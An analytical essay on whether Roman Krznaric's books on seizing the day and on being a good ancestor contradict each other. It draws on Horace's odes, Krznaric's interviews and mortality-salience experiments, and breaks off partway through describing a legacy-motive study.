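# Roman Krznaric on seizing the day and thinking long term

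## The two books and why they seem to contradict each other

Roman Krznaric (born 1970) is an Australian social philosopher who writes for general readers about how ideas change societies. He took a doctorate in political science and taught at British universities before turning to writing full time, and is now a senior research fellow at Oxford University's Centre for Eudaimonia and Human Flourishing. Three of his books deal with how people should relate to time. *Carpe Diem Regained* (April 2017) defends seizing the day. *The Good Ancestor* (July 2020) argues for thinking in decades and centuries. *History for Tomorrow* (2024) draws on the past thousand years for help with present crises.

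Krznaric's books of 2017 and 2020 appear to give opposite advice. *Carpe Diem*, the American edition of the 2017 book, describes seizing the day as a commitment "to living in this moment rather than waiting for the next". In *Becoming a Better Ancestor*, the summary of a talk, Krznaric (2020) asked how people could overcome "the tyranny of the now". Whether he contradicted himself depends on what a person would have to do to follow each piece of advice. We start with seizing the day and the eight lines of Latin it comes from.

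### Horace's ode and its last line

*Carpe diem* comes from the Roman poet Horace, who used it around 23 BCE in the eleventh poem of his first book of *Odes*. The speaker tells a woman named Leuconoe to stop asking what end the gods have planned for them and to leave Babylonian horoscopes alone. It is better, he says, to accept whatever comes, whether Jupiter grants them more winters or this one is their last. She should be wise, strain the wine and cut her long hopes down to a short span, because envious time is running away even as they speak. He ends by telling her *carpe diem, quam minimum credula postero* ("seize the day, trusting as little as possible in tomorrow"). Krznaric admits that the poem disappointed him a little when he first read it, because it lacked the effervescence he associated with the phrase.

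"Seize" is a rather violent translation of *carpe*. The Oxford classicist Llewelyn Morgan (2019), in *Pick, pluck or even savour the day*, follows the ancient commentator Porphyrio, who explained the verb as a metaphor from picking fruit to enjoy it. Horace's advice is urgent in the way that eating a ripe apple is, because the apple will soon rot. Morgan also finds an erotic charge in Horace's words to Leuconoe. Rohland (2023), in *How did ancient poets seize the day?*, also prefers "pluck the day", and says the ancient poets had in mind the pleasures of the banquet: food, wine, music and sex. They were not writing about changing careers. Krznaric knows this, and counts sensual pleasure as only one of five meanings people have given the phrase.

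The line about hope also uses a gardening metaphor. *Gathering rosebuds carpe diem* translates it closely as "prune back long hope". Horace is recommending the shortening of horizons that Krznaric would later lament. That makes this the hardest part of the poem for anyone who also wants to be a good ancestor, meaning someone whose choices future generations would have reason to be grateful for.

The closing words raise a different difficulty, partly one of translation. Krznaric prints the line as "Harvest the day and leave as little as possible for tomorrow". His 2017 essay for Prospect magazine, *Reclaiming “Carpe Diem”*, has "seize" instead of "harvest". The wording apparently comes from David West's 1997 Oxford translation, since a blog post, Vukutu's *Poem*, credits an almost identical text of the whole ode to it. The Latin has *credula*, "trusting", an adjective that describes Leuconoe,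 so a literal version would be "pluck the day, trusting the next one as little as possible". The quotation site WIST lists twenty English versions of the line, from 1666 to 2021. Seventeen refer to trust, belief, credit or faith, and none refers to leaving anything. One of the seventeen has "entrusting as little as possible to tomorrow", which suggests how a translator could get from the Latin to West's wording.

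The choice of verb changes the meaning. People leave jobs or food for tomorrow, so "leave as little as possible" is advice about how to act. Krznaric glosses the most common modern reading of the poem as "don't procrastinate; just do it". Horace's Latin is about confidence in the future. He warns Leuconoe not to count on a day that may never come, but does not say whether she should put off her work.

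The difference between West's line and the literal translation matters more when future generations are involved. Out of context, West's line could serve as a motto for the people whom Krznaric accused in 2020 of using up the world before their descendants arrive. Someone who merely distrusts tomorrow need not use everything up, and may even have a reason to save, as people buy insurance because they do not trust the future. The literal translation therefore removes one apparent contradiction between the books. But it still includes the advice to prune long hopes, which conflicts with planting a forest for one's great-grandchildren.

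Horace did not prune all of his own. He ended his third book, which he then took to be the end of the *Odes*, with the poem that appears in one online edition as *Horace’s monument* (Ode 3.30). He has completed, he boasts, a monument "more eternal than bronze" and higher than the pyramids, which neither rain nor the numberless years can destroy. "Not all of me shall die," he writes. He expects his fame to keep growing for as long as the priest climbs the Capitol with the silent Vestal. (He was too modest. The priests stopped climbing long ago and people still read him.)

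Horace wrote the two lyrics in different moods, and Krznaric himself remarks that Horace was a poet rather than a philosopher, so it would be a mistake to build a doctrine out of them. Ode 3.30 shows that Horace, who coined *carpe diem*, could look centuries ahead, but the role of future people in the poem is to praise him, and it doesn't show him caring about them.

A smaller but perhaps more telling detail in the poems is how often Horace names the exact vintage of the wine he means to open. Rohland, who points this out, argues that Roman wine stores worked as drinkable calendars, with the oldest years at the back. The unrepeatable evening depends on somebody having kept the wine unopened for years.

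### The case for the good ancestor

Krznaric took the title of his 2020 book from Jonas Salk, who led the development of the first successful polio vaccine. He told Darmody, in *A Conversation with Roman Krznaric*, that Salk had asked "Are we being good ancestors?" in a 1977 speech, and that he himself had found the idea through the Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation whose main project is a clock built to run for 10,000 years. The question gave him a way to express an older dismay. He told the journalist Huw Morris that for years he had read complaints about short-termism, the habit of giving too much weight to immediate rewards and too little to later consequences, but hardly anyone said what long-term thinking was. In the Long Now Foundation's *Six ways to think long term*, he sets the minimum for long-term thinking at "a hundred years and more".

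Krznaric attributes people's difficulty with long-term thinking partly to the brain. In a 2020 podcast interview with Mason, *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*, he calls the part that chases instant rewards the "marshmallow brain" and says it is 80 million years old and common to humans and rats. The name refers to a Stanford experiment of the 1960s, in which researchers put a marshmallow in front of a child and promised a second one if the child could resist for fifteen minutes. Most children, he says, snatched it. He calls the capacity to plan the "acorn brain", places it in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the head, and says it is only a couple of million years old. A chimpanzee will strip a stick to poke into a termite hole, but it will never make a dozen such tools and set them aside for next week. Krznaric takes this point from the psychologist Daniel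 Gilbert, whose *Stumbling on Happiness* he recommended to Henderson in *The Best Books for Long-Term Thinking*.

The marshmallow experiment supports less than the names suggest. A child who waits fifteen minutes for a second marshmallow eats it herself, so the experiment shows that she can postpone her own pleasure, but not whether she would give up a sweet for a stranger or for someone not yet born. The idea of an acorn brain has a similar weakness, because people can use their ability to plan for any purpose. Krznaric himself gives the examples of Hitler, who wanted a thousand-year Reich, and Gus Levy of Goldman Sachs, who called the bank greedy, but "long-term greedy".

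In interviews, Krznaric gives a location and an age for each "brain" but cites no experiment that sets the two against each other. Finding the brain region people use to plan next week would not show that they are equipped to care about the next century. He told Henderson that people need "a new story about human nature", and the contrast is best read as part of such a story, with memorable labels for two things that people plainly do.

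Krznaric puts much of the blame for short-term thinking on culture. The first mechanical clocks, in the fourteenth century, chimed perhaps once an hour. By 1700 clocks had minute hands, and by 1800 they had second hands. Merchants needed to measure time, then factory owners to time their workers, and now traders follow prices by the nanosecond. When Krznaric watched a recording of himself discussing long-term thinking on Sky News, he saw a share price flickering above his head. He also blames the free-market economics of the decades since Salk's speech for a preference for quick money.

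Governments also favour the short term when they discount future benefits. An official assessing a tidal power scheme gives each benefit less weight the further in the future it falls, like compound interest in reverse. Krznaric told Mason that benefits more than fifty years away are basically swept aside. At a rate of 4 per cent a year, £100 of benefit counts for about £14 if it arrives in fifty years and about four pence if it arrives in two hundred, so his claim is a little strong for fifty years but about right for two hundred. Economists defend discounting by arguing that later generations will be richer and better equipped. Krznaric replies that no amount of money can reverse the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, which is a good answer for irreversible losses but a weaker one for others.

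Krznaric calls the attitude behind all this *tempus nullius*, "nobody's time". He grew up in Australia, which the British colonised as if no one lived there, under the doctrine now known as *terra nullius*, "nobody's land". He argues that the rich world treats the future in the same way, as an empty territory in which to dump nuclear waste and ecological damage. The people who will live there cannot vote or block a bridge in protest. He compares the 7.7 billion people alive when he was writing with the nearly seven trillion who would be born over the next 50,000 years if this century's birth rate held throughout. That is a very strong assumption, but the moral point would hold for a much smaller number.

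Some things have pushed the other way, and among the developments that have lengthened people's time horizons he names climate science and the long-term risks from artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics. To these he adds six ways to think long term, which Morris and Triodos' *Q&A with Roman Krznaric* both list:

- **Deep-time humility:** grasp how brief a human life is on the scale of the cosmos.
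- **Legacy mindset:** act with a view to how people of the future will remember you.
- **Intergenerational justice:** ask what the living owe to those who come later.
- **Cathedral thinking:** start projects that will not be finished within your lifetime.
- **Holistic forecasting:** look decades and centuries ahead at the whole picture, beyond the interests of one company or institution.
- **Transcendent goal:** choose an ultimate purpose to steer by, which for Krznaric is thriving within the limits of one planet.

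### Three places where the books could clash

"Live for today" and "think of the future" conflict on at least three issues (attention, gratification and morality), though they sound like a single disagreement. Resolving one of these conflicts may not resolve the others.

The books seem to conflict over where a person's attention should be. Horace wants Leuconoe to stop trying to see into the future. Krznaric described to Darmody an exercise in which he pictures his daughter at her ninetieth birthday party, looks out of the window at the world around her, and then sees someone put her first great-grandchild in her arms. Nobody can do that while wholly absorbed in the present. But a person can do the two at different times, so the conflict is serious only if seizing the day means keeping one's mind on the present as a settled way of life. Krznaric denied this in 2017, complaining that the mindfulness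 movement had encouraged people to reduce *carpe diem* to living in the here and now.

The marshmallow image is about gratification, the choice between taking a pleasure now and holding back for something later. On this, Krznaric is more consistent than his titles suggest. In 2017 he objected that consumer culture had turned seizing the day into one-click shopping, and in 2020 he still used the "buy now" button as his example of what is wrong with the marshmallow brain. Yet he also counted hedonism among the worthwhile ways to seize the day, so he needs to explain which pleasures a good ancestor may take. Nor is holding back necessarily noble, since someone who skips holidays to build up a pension does nothing for future generations.

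The remaining conflict is moral, between people alive now and people who do not yet exist. Better scheduling or stronger self-control won't settle it, because the two groups can have claims on the same money. Krznaric's father, for example, came to Australia from Poland as a refugee after the Second World War and struggled to make ends meet. In the 2017 book, Krznaric cites him as a man for whom *carpe diem* living was an unaffordable luxury. Talking to Darmody in 2020, he brings his father up again to ask what right anyone has to demand long-term thinking from people who are just trying to get by. His father wanted security and stability, and a government that pays for those today has less to spend on the people of 2150.

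## What Krznaric means by seizing the day

Krznaric worked out what *carpe diem* means mainly by looking at how people have used it. He and a small team led by Tim Smith-Laing searched newspapers, novels, sermons, song lyrics and speeches dating back to the sixteenth century for the Latin phrase and its English relatives "seize the day" and "seize the moment". The sources were mostly in English, and Krznaric puts their number in the hundreds in *Carpe Diem Regained* but in the thousands in his article for Time. In the book, he sorts what they found into five meanings: opportunity, hedonism, presence, spontaneity and politics.

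Krznaric classifies the meanings of seizing the day by what people do, but does not say how far ahead each requires them to look. Judging by his examples, this ranges from a single breath to several decades.

### Five meanings, five horizons

The most common meaning of "seize the day" is taking an opportunity, which accounts for three-quarters of the phrase's uses in The Times since the nineteenth century. Krznaric opens the book with Bernard Jordan, an 89-year-old former naval officer who in 2014 slipped out of his care home in Hove and took the ferry to Normandy for the seventieth anniversary of D-Day. He died six months later. Krznaric's more everyday examples are changing career and rescuing a relationship. Even when the chance lasts only a day, the person who takes it is usually thinking years ahead. In *Three Ways To Seize The Day* (2017), he advises an accountant who dreams of designing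 websites to try freelance work at weekends before resigning.

His remarks on procrastination also assume a future. In the blog posts collected under *Nine Digital Postcards to Change Your Life*, he defines it as voluntarily delaying something one intends to do while expecting to be worse off for the delay. Only someone with an intention can procrastinate. (He calculated that he had spent at least 21,500 minutes not writing the book, which is about nine working weeks.)

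His example of hedonism is Andrew Marvell's seventeenth-century poem "To His Coy Mistress", in which the speaker, thinking roughly one night ahead, urges a woman to sleep with him before they grow old and die. Krznaric defends such pleasures against what he calls a new puritanism in books about happiness, which recommend breathing exercises but never a large slice of chocolate cake. His defence does not extend to secret affairs, Lamborghinis or cocaine addiction. An affair may hurt a spouse and an addiction hurts the addict, but it is less obvious what is wrong with the Lamborghini if pleasure is a good reason to do things.

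Presence means being absorbed in the current moment, and it has the shortest time horizon of the five. Krznaric's examples include dancing and extreme sports as well as meditation. Spontaneity means dropping plans and routines. His model is the street carnival of the late Middle Ages, a period that the historian Barbara Ehrenreich describes as "one long outdoor party" with bouts of hard labour in between. A spontaneous person may enjoy the consequences of an act for years, but does not work them out beforehand.

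Krznaric thinks people most often forget the political meaning of carpe diem. By this he means people seizing an opportunity together, and his example in Prospect is the "pink hats" of the women's march against Donald Trump. He also cites the Germans who breached the Berlin Wall on the night of 9 November 1989. They acted within hours, but presumably wanted the wall to stay open for good. People who defend elections and parliaments presumably want a lasting result too. In *To seize back democracy we need carpe diem politics*, an essay for openDemocracy, Krznaric treats the possible end of representative democracy as a reason to seize the day. One of his slighter political examples is Bill Clinton, who said "seize the day" eleven times in speeches on the last day of his 1996 campaign, referring to the opportunity to re-elect him.

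### What the hijackers replace

Krznaric argues that four forces have hijacked *carpe diem*, by which he means that they have reduced it to something smaller. He gives each a variation on the Nike slogan "Just Do It": consumer culture (Just Buy It), time management (Just Plan It), digital entertainment (Just Watch It) and mindfulness (Just Breathe). He uses the original slogan to stand for the uncorrupted idea, which is a little awkward because it was written to sell shoes and consumer culture is one of the four forces.

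Krznaric names a different hijacker in his Prospect essay, the "you only live once" or YOLO mentality, which prizes novelty and thrills, though in the opening pages of the book he treats #yolo as one of the modern forms of Horace's message.

One-click shopping replaces choosing how to live. Freedom is becoming "a mere choice between brands", according to the book's page on Krznaric's website. A Black Friday shopper does choose something, but the seller has picked the goods and the day, and has added "while stocks last" to hurry the decision.

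Krznaric argues that screens replace direct experience. He dates his interest in the subject to a day when he was carrying a biography of the travel writer Patrick Leigh Fermor upstairs to his study. Fermor had walked across Europe in the 1930s with Horace's *Odes* in his pocket, and Krznaric asked himself why he was so keen to read about such a life instead of living one. He admits the irony of responding by writing another book. Since books could replace direct experience long before smartphones existed, his case against screens depends on how much of life they take up.

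The figures he gives for this are weak. He says that people check their phones 110 times a day on average, or about once every nine waking minutes, and his endnote cites an article in the Daily Mail. A glance at the time and an hour of videos each count as one check. In Prospect he has people "glued to our iGadgets around ten hours per day" and gives no source. Ten hours is well over half of a waking day and can hardly all be entertainment, since many people work at a screen. Both figures are at least nine years old, so neither is good evidence of how people live in 2026. The complaint could still be right, and most readers can check it against their own evenings.

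Krznaric uses the film *The Bucket List* to illustrate how thrill-seeking replaces commitment. Two dying men go skydiving and ride motorbikes along the Great Wall of China. They discover that these adventures matter less to them than their families, and one makes peace with his daughter and the other with his wife. The story is weak evidence because a scriptwriter invented it, but it does show that Krznaric values long relationships and counts them among the things a person can seize.

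Krznaric argues that time management replaces spontaneity. In 2017 he blamed the Protestant Reformation and the factory clock for the decline of carnival. Across the two books, he blames the clock both for making people plan too much and for making them look too little ahead. Both can be true, because someone who has booked every half-hour of the next three weeks may never have thought about the year 2100. The remedies are different, though, since spontaneity requires leaving more time unscheduled and a project like building a cathedral requires planning further ahead.

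### The dispute over mindfulness

With his fourth hijacker, Krznaric attacks the most literal way of living for today, immersion in the present moment. He says that about 20 per cent of recent uses of *carpe diem* have this meaning, and that this is unprecedented. The figure comes from his own database, for 2005 to 2015. In Prospect he presents it as a share of media references, which a search of texts can measure. In the book he turns it into one-fifth of "people today", though journalists and bloggers are not a random sample of people.

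Krznaric also somewhat overstates how new it is to read carpe diem as present-moment awareness. Classicists would point out that concern with the present is as old as the motif. Rohland's *A Requiem for Carpe Diem* defines it as "a combination of insight into human mortality and an admonition to present enjoyment". Its opening example is a tombstone of the second century AD from what is now Turkey, inscribed with a song and its musical notation, which tells the reader to shine and not be sad because life is short. But the ancient poems encourage banqueting, not meditation. The reading of Horace as a poet of moderation who savoured each moment goes back to at least 1963, the date of one of the works Krznaric cites for it. Krznaric is probably right about ordinary English usage, in which the sense of present-moment awareness seems to be recent.

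He argues more convincingly that the reading is narrow, since even people who want to live in the present have other ways to do it. In Time he names three. Flow is absorption in a demanding activity such as a fast basketball game. Exuberance is a temperament that Theodore Roosevelt had and that the psychologist Kay Redfield Jamison finds in 6 to 10 per cent of people. Ecstasy, in the Greek sense of stepping outside oneself, can come from sex or from dancing at a rave.

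Krznaric's moral objection to secular mindfulness courses came from Matthieu Ricard, a French Buddhist monk who has meditated for four decades. When Krznaric asked him about the courses, Ricard replied that one could have "a very mindful sniper", calm, focused and free of judgement. He also described a study at the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig, in which a mindfulness course helped people cope with stress but had no discernible effect on how they treated others. Ricard objected to mindfulness without the compassion that Buddhists teach alongside it. Krznaric has meditated for years and does not want anyone to give it up.

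Jon Kabat-Zinn, who invented the best-known secular course, Mindfulness-Based Stress Reduction, describes the practice differently. He told the interviewer Sean Illing that its opposite is mindlessness, a state in which people lose touch with things that may be "vital to living life fully". On this account mindfulness hardly competes with seizing opportunities, because a person on autopilot will not notice them. Kabat-Zinn also looks to the future. Ronald Purser, a critic of the movement, quotes him in *McMindfulness* as saying that mindfulness "may actually be the only promise the species and the planet have" for getting through the next couple of hundred years. That period is twice the minimum Krznaric later set for long-term thinking. The claim is a wild exaggeration, and the Leipzig study, if Ricard reported it correctly, gives no reason to think that calmer people would look after their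 descendants.

An article in INSEAD Knowledge, published by the business school INSEAD, accepts the present-moment reading and tells readers to savour every moment, but it warns them not to confuse *carpe diem* with hedonism, which is one of Krznaric's readings. Gilbert supports Krznaric's broader view in *The Present Is Not All There Is To Happiness*, arguing that a present cut off from past and future cannot supply happiness by itself.

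I think most readers would agree that Krznaric wins the argument about breadth, but his moral objection also applies to his own ideal, because a sniper waits for an opportunity and takes it. Krznaric concedes something close to this when he mentions the bankers who seized their chances before the 2008 financial crash.

### Choosing a life

Krznaric thinks the runaway veteran, the seducer and the crowd at the Berlin Wall have two things in common, the fear of death and choice. He called the book's last chapter "I Choose, Therefore I Am", and his website advertises the book as "Nexistentialism", an existentialism for an age of too much information.

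Jean-Paul Sartre brought existentialism to a wide public. Reynolds and Renaudie, in *Jean-Paul Sartre*, describe how thousands of Parisians packed into his lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism* in late 1945. Sartre's first principle, in a passage that Heroic reproduces, is that people have no nature fixed in advance and are only what they make of themselves. Krznaric agrees that life has no ultimate meaning, "whether written in scripture, the stars or our DNA", and concludes that people have to create it. He says *carpe diem* helps by focusing attention "not so much on what we choose but that we choose".

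In the book, Krznaric's commitment to "living in this moment rather than waiting for the next" follows two others, to being active instead of passive and to pursuing one's own path. He is objecting to waiting, so the commitment is compatible with long-term work, such as beginning a ten-year project.

Choosing in Sartre's sense also concerns the future. Sartre says a person "will not be anything until later", so what someone does today helps make a life that is still unfinished. Krznaric does not spell out this point about time in his opening chapter, but he came close to it in an earlier interview with Ash, in *The best books on The Art of Living*. There he praised Viktor Frankl, the psychiatrist who survived several Nazi camps and thought that prisoners with a future goal were the most likely to live. One man had kept going because only he could finish the scientific textbook he had been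 writing. In the same interview Krznaric suggested that people short of time should think themselves "more into the present", evidently seeing no conflict between this and having a future goal.

The existentialist argument connects what a person does today with the rest of their own life, but not yet with other people's lives. Frankl's scientist hoped to finish the textbook himself, and a person who is conscious of choosing could choose to build flood defences or to collect sports cars.

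Krznaric leaves open what people should choose, which may explain why sympathetic readers interpreted the book differently. The journalist Davies gives most prominence to youthful opportunity, as in the film *Dead Poets Society*, and lists the pursuit of pleasure among the "less noble, more self-interested" meanings. Krznaric wanted to rescue hedonism from that reputation. A reviewer for The Australian, whom Krznaric quotes on his website, took the book to mean that nobody finds personal satisfaction without "community awareness and collective harmony". Sustained criticism of the book is hard to find, and much of the praise comes from endorsements, which don't help decide between these readings.

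### An enemy in common

The simplest link between *Carpe Diem Regained* and *The Good Ancestor* is that both attack impulse and distraction. A rough reconstruction of how this could reconcile the two books is that someone who cannot leave a phone alone for nine minutes will neither notice the day's opportunities nor think about the next century, so the same self-control helps with both.

This works well for opportunity. Jordan got up early, put on his best suit and covered the medals, so his escape was not an impulse. It also works for politics, since a movement that loses interest after one afternoon achieves little. It works only partly for presence. Krznaric says that meditation rescued him from digital distraction, so it trains an ability that a good ancestor needs. But the rush of an extreme sport is hard to distinguish from the thrill-seeking he condemns.

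Hedonism and spontaneity fall outside the link. The hedonist takes the immediate reward, like a child who eats the marshmallow at once. Krznaric could reply that she chooses her pleasure while the online shopper merely reacts, but the shopper also chooses, and on Sartre's principle his choices make him who he is. Spontaneity is even harder to separate from impulse, because often the only difference is how the decision looks afterwards. Krznaric recommends abandoning plans, yet he also praises procrastination for protecting people from "unwise and impulsive decisions".

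Sorting pleasures by what they use up is more promising. Krznaric told Ash how much he admired Henry David Thoreau, who preferred listening to birds from his cabin door to earning the money for a new sofa, and who would have had plenty of ideas for people trying to live "carbon-lite". Marvell's night of love does no harm to later generations. A flight booked at lunchtime for a weekend by the sea is just as spontaneous, but it leaves carbon dioxide in the air for other people. The objection to the flight comes from the concern in *The Good Ancestor* for living within the limits of one planet. A ban on impulse would rule out both the flight and the night of love.

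## How awareness of death could serve both aims

Awareness of death links the two books better than self-control does, because Krznaric himself uses it when he discusses either subject. A person who is reminded that she will die sees her remaining time as scarce and asks what matters enough to spend it on. She may answer that she should live more fully now, or that she should leave something behind for people who will outlive her. Krznaric mostly recommended the first in 2017 and the second in 2020. This chain of reasoning is a reconstruction from remarks he made years apart, and it does not determine which answer a person will give.

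### Krznaric's two answers to death

In *Carpe Diem Regained*, Krznaric calls all five ways of seizing the day strategies that people invented to "inoculate themselves against the reality of death". He borrows an image from the Venerable Bede, an eighth-century English monk, who compared a human life to a sparrow that flies in at one door of a king's hall on a stormy night and straight out at another. Bede used the comparison to argue for believing in God, whereas Krznaric concludes from it that we should seize the day.

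In *Got 3 minutes to think about death?*, a 2017 post on his website, Krznaric complains of "death denial" among modern people and calls engaging with death "one of the best ways we know to seize the day". As a remedy, he describes six thought experiments, or "death teasers", in *Ready to Start Living?*, a 2017 essay for YES! Magazine. He likes to imagine them as the sides of a die. One comes from Nietzsche, who asked whether people would willingly live their whole lives over again for ever. In another, Krznaric imagines a dinner party in the afterlife where the other guests are the people he could have become. Most of the six concern how well a person's own life is going.

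The best-known way to use awareness of death is to live each day as if it were your last, an idea Krznaric takes from the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. He doubts this advice because it might encourage people to spend all their savings or start an affair, and "just because it's your last day doesn't mean it's everybody else's too". Three years before *The Good Ancestor* came out, he was already objecting to a crude kind of *carpe diem* on behalf of the people who outlive us.

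Another teaser is to imagine having six months to live. Krznaric warns against responding with a bucket list, partly because of its carbon footprint, and prefers the example of the 1952 Japanese film *Ikiru*. Kanji Watanabe, a self-serving Tokyo bureaucrat with stomach cancer, spends his last months helping mothers in a slum to build a playground, and dies happy on one of its swings. Watanabe gives both answers to death with one act, since his own life finally means something to him and the children keep the playground. This may be the closest Krznaric came in 2017 to joining the two ideas. But the playground is for children who are already alive, which falls far short of the hundred years Krznaric later set as the minimum for long-term thinking.

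Real encounters with death have mixed effects. Krznaric told Darmody that about a third of people who have near-death experiences transform their lives, for instance by changing jobs or travelling the world with their children. Another third become depressed or anxious, and the rest just get on with life. He said he had discussed this research in *Carpe Diem Regained* but did not name a study, and three equal shares sound more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. The shares would also depend on whom one counts. Binns and Gruman (2025), in *How a near-death experience can change the way you live*, use the term for experiences that some people report after a close brush with death, so it does not cover everyone who has nearly died.

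If his figures are roughly right, two-thirds of people who are reminded of death never resolve to live differently. The changes he describes in the remaining third are all ways of seizing the day, and none involves a long-term project such as planting a forest.

Krznaric's turn towards the long term owed more to imagining his own death. In a 2021 interview for the podcast Two Pages with MBS, he described a workshop on a hillside in south-west England, where the organisers asked everyone to close their eyes and think of a young person they cared about. He chose his daughter, who was then ten. He stepped forward and pictured her thirty years later, then stepped forward again and pictured her at her ninetieth birthday party. She was about to make a speech when she saw a photograph of her dead father on the mantelpiece, and she decided to tell the guests about the legacy he had left her and their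 world. The participants then had to write the speech.

Krznaric said that describing the exercise still made his hair stand on end. He realised afterwards that his daughter could easily be alive in 2100, which made the distant future "an intimate family fact". The exercise reminds people of death, but gently, because in it the father has been dead for decades and the party is going well. It is also an example of his legacy mindset. He has since talked about legacies to British members of parliament from left, centre and right, and says they all understood the wish to leave one. That is encouraging, although a politician can agree with it without committing to anything.

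Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, apparently asked himself every morning whether he would want to do what he was about to do if this were his last day. Later in the interview, Krznaric called this "a kind of carpe diem mantra" and said that people could "equally" ask themselves, "how can I be a good ancestor today?" His example is a shopper who picks up green beans flown in from Kenya and reconsiders buying them. Jobs valued his question for much larger decisions. In a speech that Psyche quotes, he told graduates that remembering he would soon be dead helped him with "the big choices in life", because pride and the fear of failure fell away.

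Krznaric offers the two questions as similar daily habits. He does not say that asking one leads to asking the other, but it arguably could. Someone who takes the last-day question literally sets aside only her own future. She no longer has any reason to pay into her pension, but she has as much reason as ever to plant a tree for her granddaughter. She can still act for the pleasure of the day and the good of other people. Experiments would be needed to show whether people who think about death actually make choices like planting the tree.

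### Reminders of death

Most of the relevant experiments draw on terror management theory. Its proponents argue that people want to go on living, know they will die, and keep their anxiety down by feeling they belong to something lasting, such as a culture, a religion or a family line. Psychologists use the term mortality salience for being reminded of one's own death. Wade-Benzoni (2006), in *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future*, predicted that people who had been reminded in this way would be more generous to future generations than to needy people alive today, because helping the future does more to satisfy the wish for immortality.

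Wade-Benzoni, Tost and colleagues (2012), in *It’s Only a Matter of Time*, tested the prediction twice. In one experiment, 54 students read a news story about either a death in an aircraft accident or a Russian mathematician. They then entered a $1,000 lottery and could set aside part of any winnings for charity. Some heard that the charity met immediate needs, and others that it made lasting improvements. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Fear of Death Prompts Leaders to Look Towards the Future*, students who had read about the death offered an average of $236 when the charity was described as future-oriented and $40 when it was described as meeting immediate needs. Those who had read about the mathematician favoured present needs.

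In the other experiment, 71 people imagined being vice-president of an energy company that had discovered an efficient new source of energy. They decided how much the company should use now and how much to allocate elsewhere. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*, the rest could go to another organisation now, another organisation in the future, or their own company in the future. People who had read about the death allocated more to future recipients, which was associated with feeling connected to them.

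The sixfold difference in donations is striking, but the samples were tiny. The students were divided by story and charity into four groups of about 13, and the energy experiment had only about 12 people per group. A few unusually generous students could change the average donations a lot. The students were also promising money they had not won.

Kelley and Schmeichel (2015), in *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, put Horace's advice to the test and printed his line about trusting tomorrow at the head of their introduction. If death makes people seize the day, it should make them want their money sooner. They had 118 students write about either their own death or a painful dental procedure, then choose between $50 now and larger sums in three months. Students who had written about death would wait for $66.67 on average, while the others wanted $72.84. The standardised difference,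 *d*, was 0.49. (By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.)

So thinking about death made the students more patient, contrary to a simple reading of *carpe diem*. However, the money was hypothetical and, like the second marshmallow, would have gone to the person who waited.

Kelley and Schmeichel also cite contrary results. Griskevicius and colleagues found that people who had read an article about violence and death preferred smaller, earlier rewards, especially if they had grown up with few resources. In other experiments, reminders of death increased gambling, sunbathing and the intention to drive dangerously among people whose self-esteem depended on such things. Kelley and Schmeichel suggest that people plan ahead while they are focused on death, then become more impulsive once that focus fades. If they are right, Jobs's question would help people plan ahead only for a short time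 after they asked it.

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2018) ran a more demanding test in *The Impact of Mortality Salience on Intergenerational Altruism*. They analysed answers from 299 online workers in the United States, each of whom had written about dying, visiting the dentist or shopping for groceries. They included the dentist to check whether any unpleasant thought would have the same effect as thinking about death, and writing about it lowered people's mood about as much. After a short word puzzle, participants chose whether the needs of the current generation or of future generations should have priority. Future generations were the choice of 63.2 per cent of those who had written about death, 51.5 per cent of the dentist group and 45.7 per cent of the grocery group.

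The death group differed significantly from the shopping group, but not from the dentist group. The death and dentist groups each had just under a hundred people, so Hu and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference of twelve percentage points. Their result leaves open whether thinking about death does more for future generations than thinking about the dentist. Participants also gave up nothing by saying that the future should come first.

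Participants also rated the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 targets that the United Nations set for 2030 on issues such as poverty, inequality and climate change. Here the reminder of death lowered the average rating of the social goals to 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.99 in the dentist group and 4.00 among the shoppers. People who had written about dying also rated the ecological goals lowest, though not significantly lower than the dentist group did. The declines appeared only among men.

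Hu and colleagues suggest that people who think about death hold more tightly to their own culture, and that Americans may have seen a global agenda as a threat to theirs. Krznaric, however, wants good ancestors to care about people outside their own group. He complained to Darmody that Norway saves for its own future citizens while selling the world oil and gas. If reminders of death strengthen national loyalty, they could lead more countries to act as Norway does.

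Thoughts of death may also make people less willing to give their time, which complicates the step about scarce time. In *Silver Lining of Haze*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2020) had 110 people in China read about either a heavily polluted day or a clear one, then described an appeal for a student with lung cancer. Those who had read about the haze were more willing to give money (5.71 against 5.25 on a seven-point scale) but less willing to give time (4.67 against 5.19). In a follow-up with 101 people, thoughts of death statistically accounted for the pattern. The groups in the original experiment did not differ reliably in how much money they offered or in how many left an email address to volunteer, so the evidence concerns intentions more than behaviour.

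Still, it makes sense that people who feel short of time will guard it. They might give money to help future generations but keep their time for leisure. Krznaric needs them to give time too, because protest movements and cathedrals both take up a lot of people's time.

Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reminders of death increased materialism and the preference for luxury goods. That would be a problem for Krznaric, who complained in 2017 that shopping had replaced living. According to the Association for Psychological Science, a 2016 review by Juhl and Routledge found that such reminders can also provoke anxiety and harm well-being, as one might expect from the traumatised third in Krznaric's account.

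A deeper problem with this research is that Wade-Benzoni's prediction came from terror management theory, and a large project failed to reproduce one of that theory's classic experiments. In Many Labs 4, published in 2022, Klein and colleagues tried to repeat a 1994 experiment in which Americans thinking about death showed a stronger preference for a writer who praised their country over one who criticised it. Seventeen laboratories tested about 1,550 people and found no such effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised them. Some supporters of the theory dispute how the team analysed the data. The project did not test generosity to future generations, but it was far larger than Wade-Benzoni's experiments with her colleagues.

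### Questions about legacy

Researchers can also ask people what they want to pass on, without focusing on death. Psychologists call the wish to have a lasting effect on others after one's death a legacy motive. In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) recruited 312 Americans online and had about half of them write a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The researchers asked this group to think of ways they would have a positive impact, such as teaching skills to others. All participants then answered questions about climate change and could give an environmental charity part of a $10 bonus they might receive.

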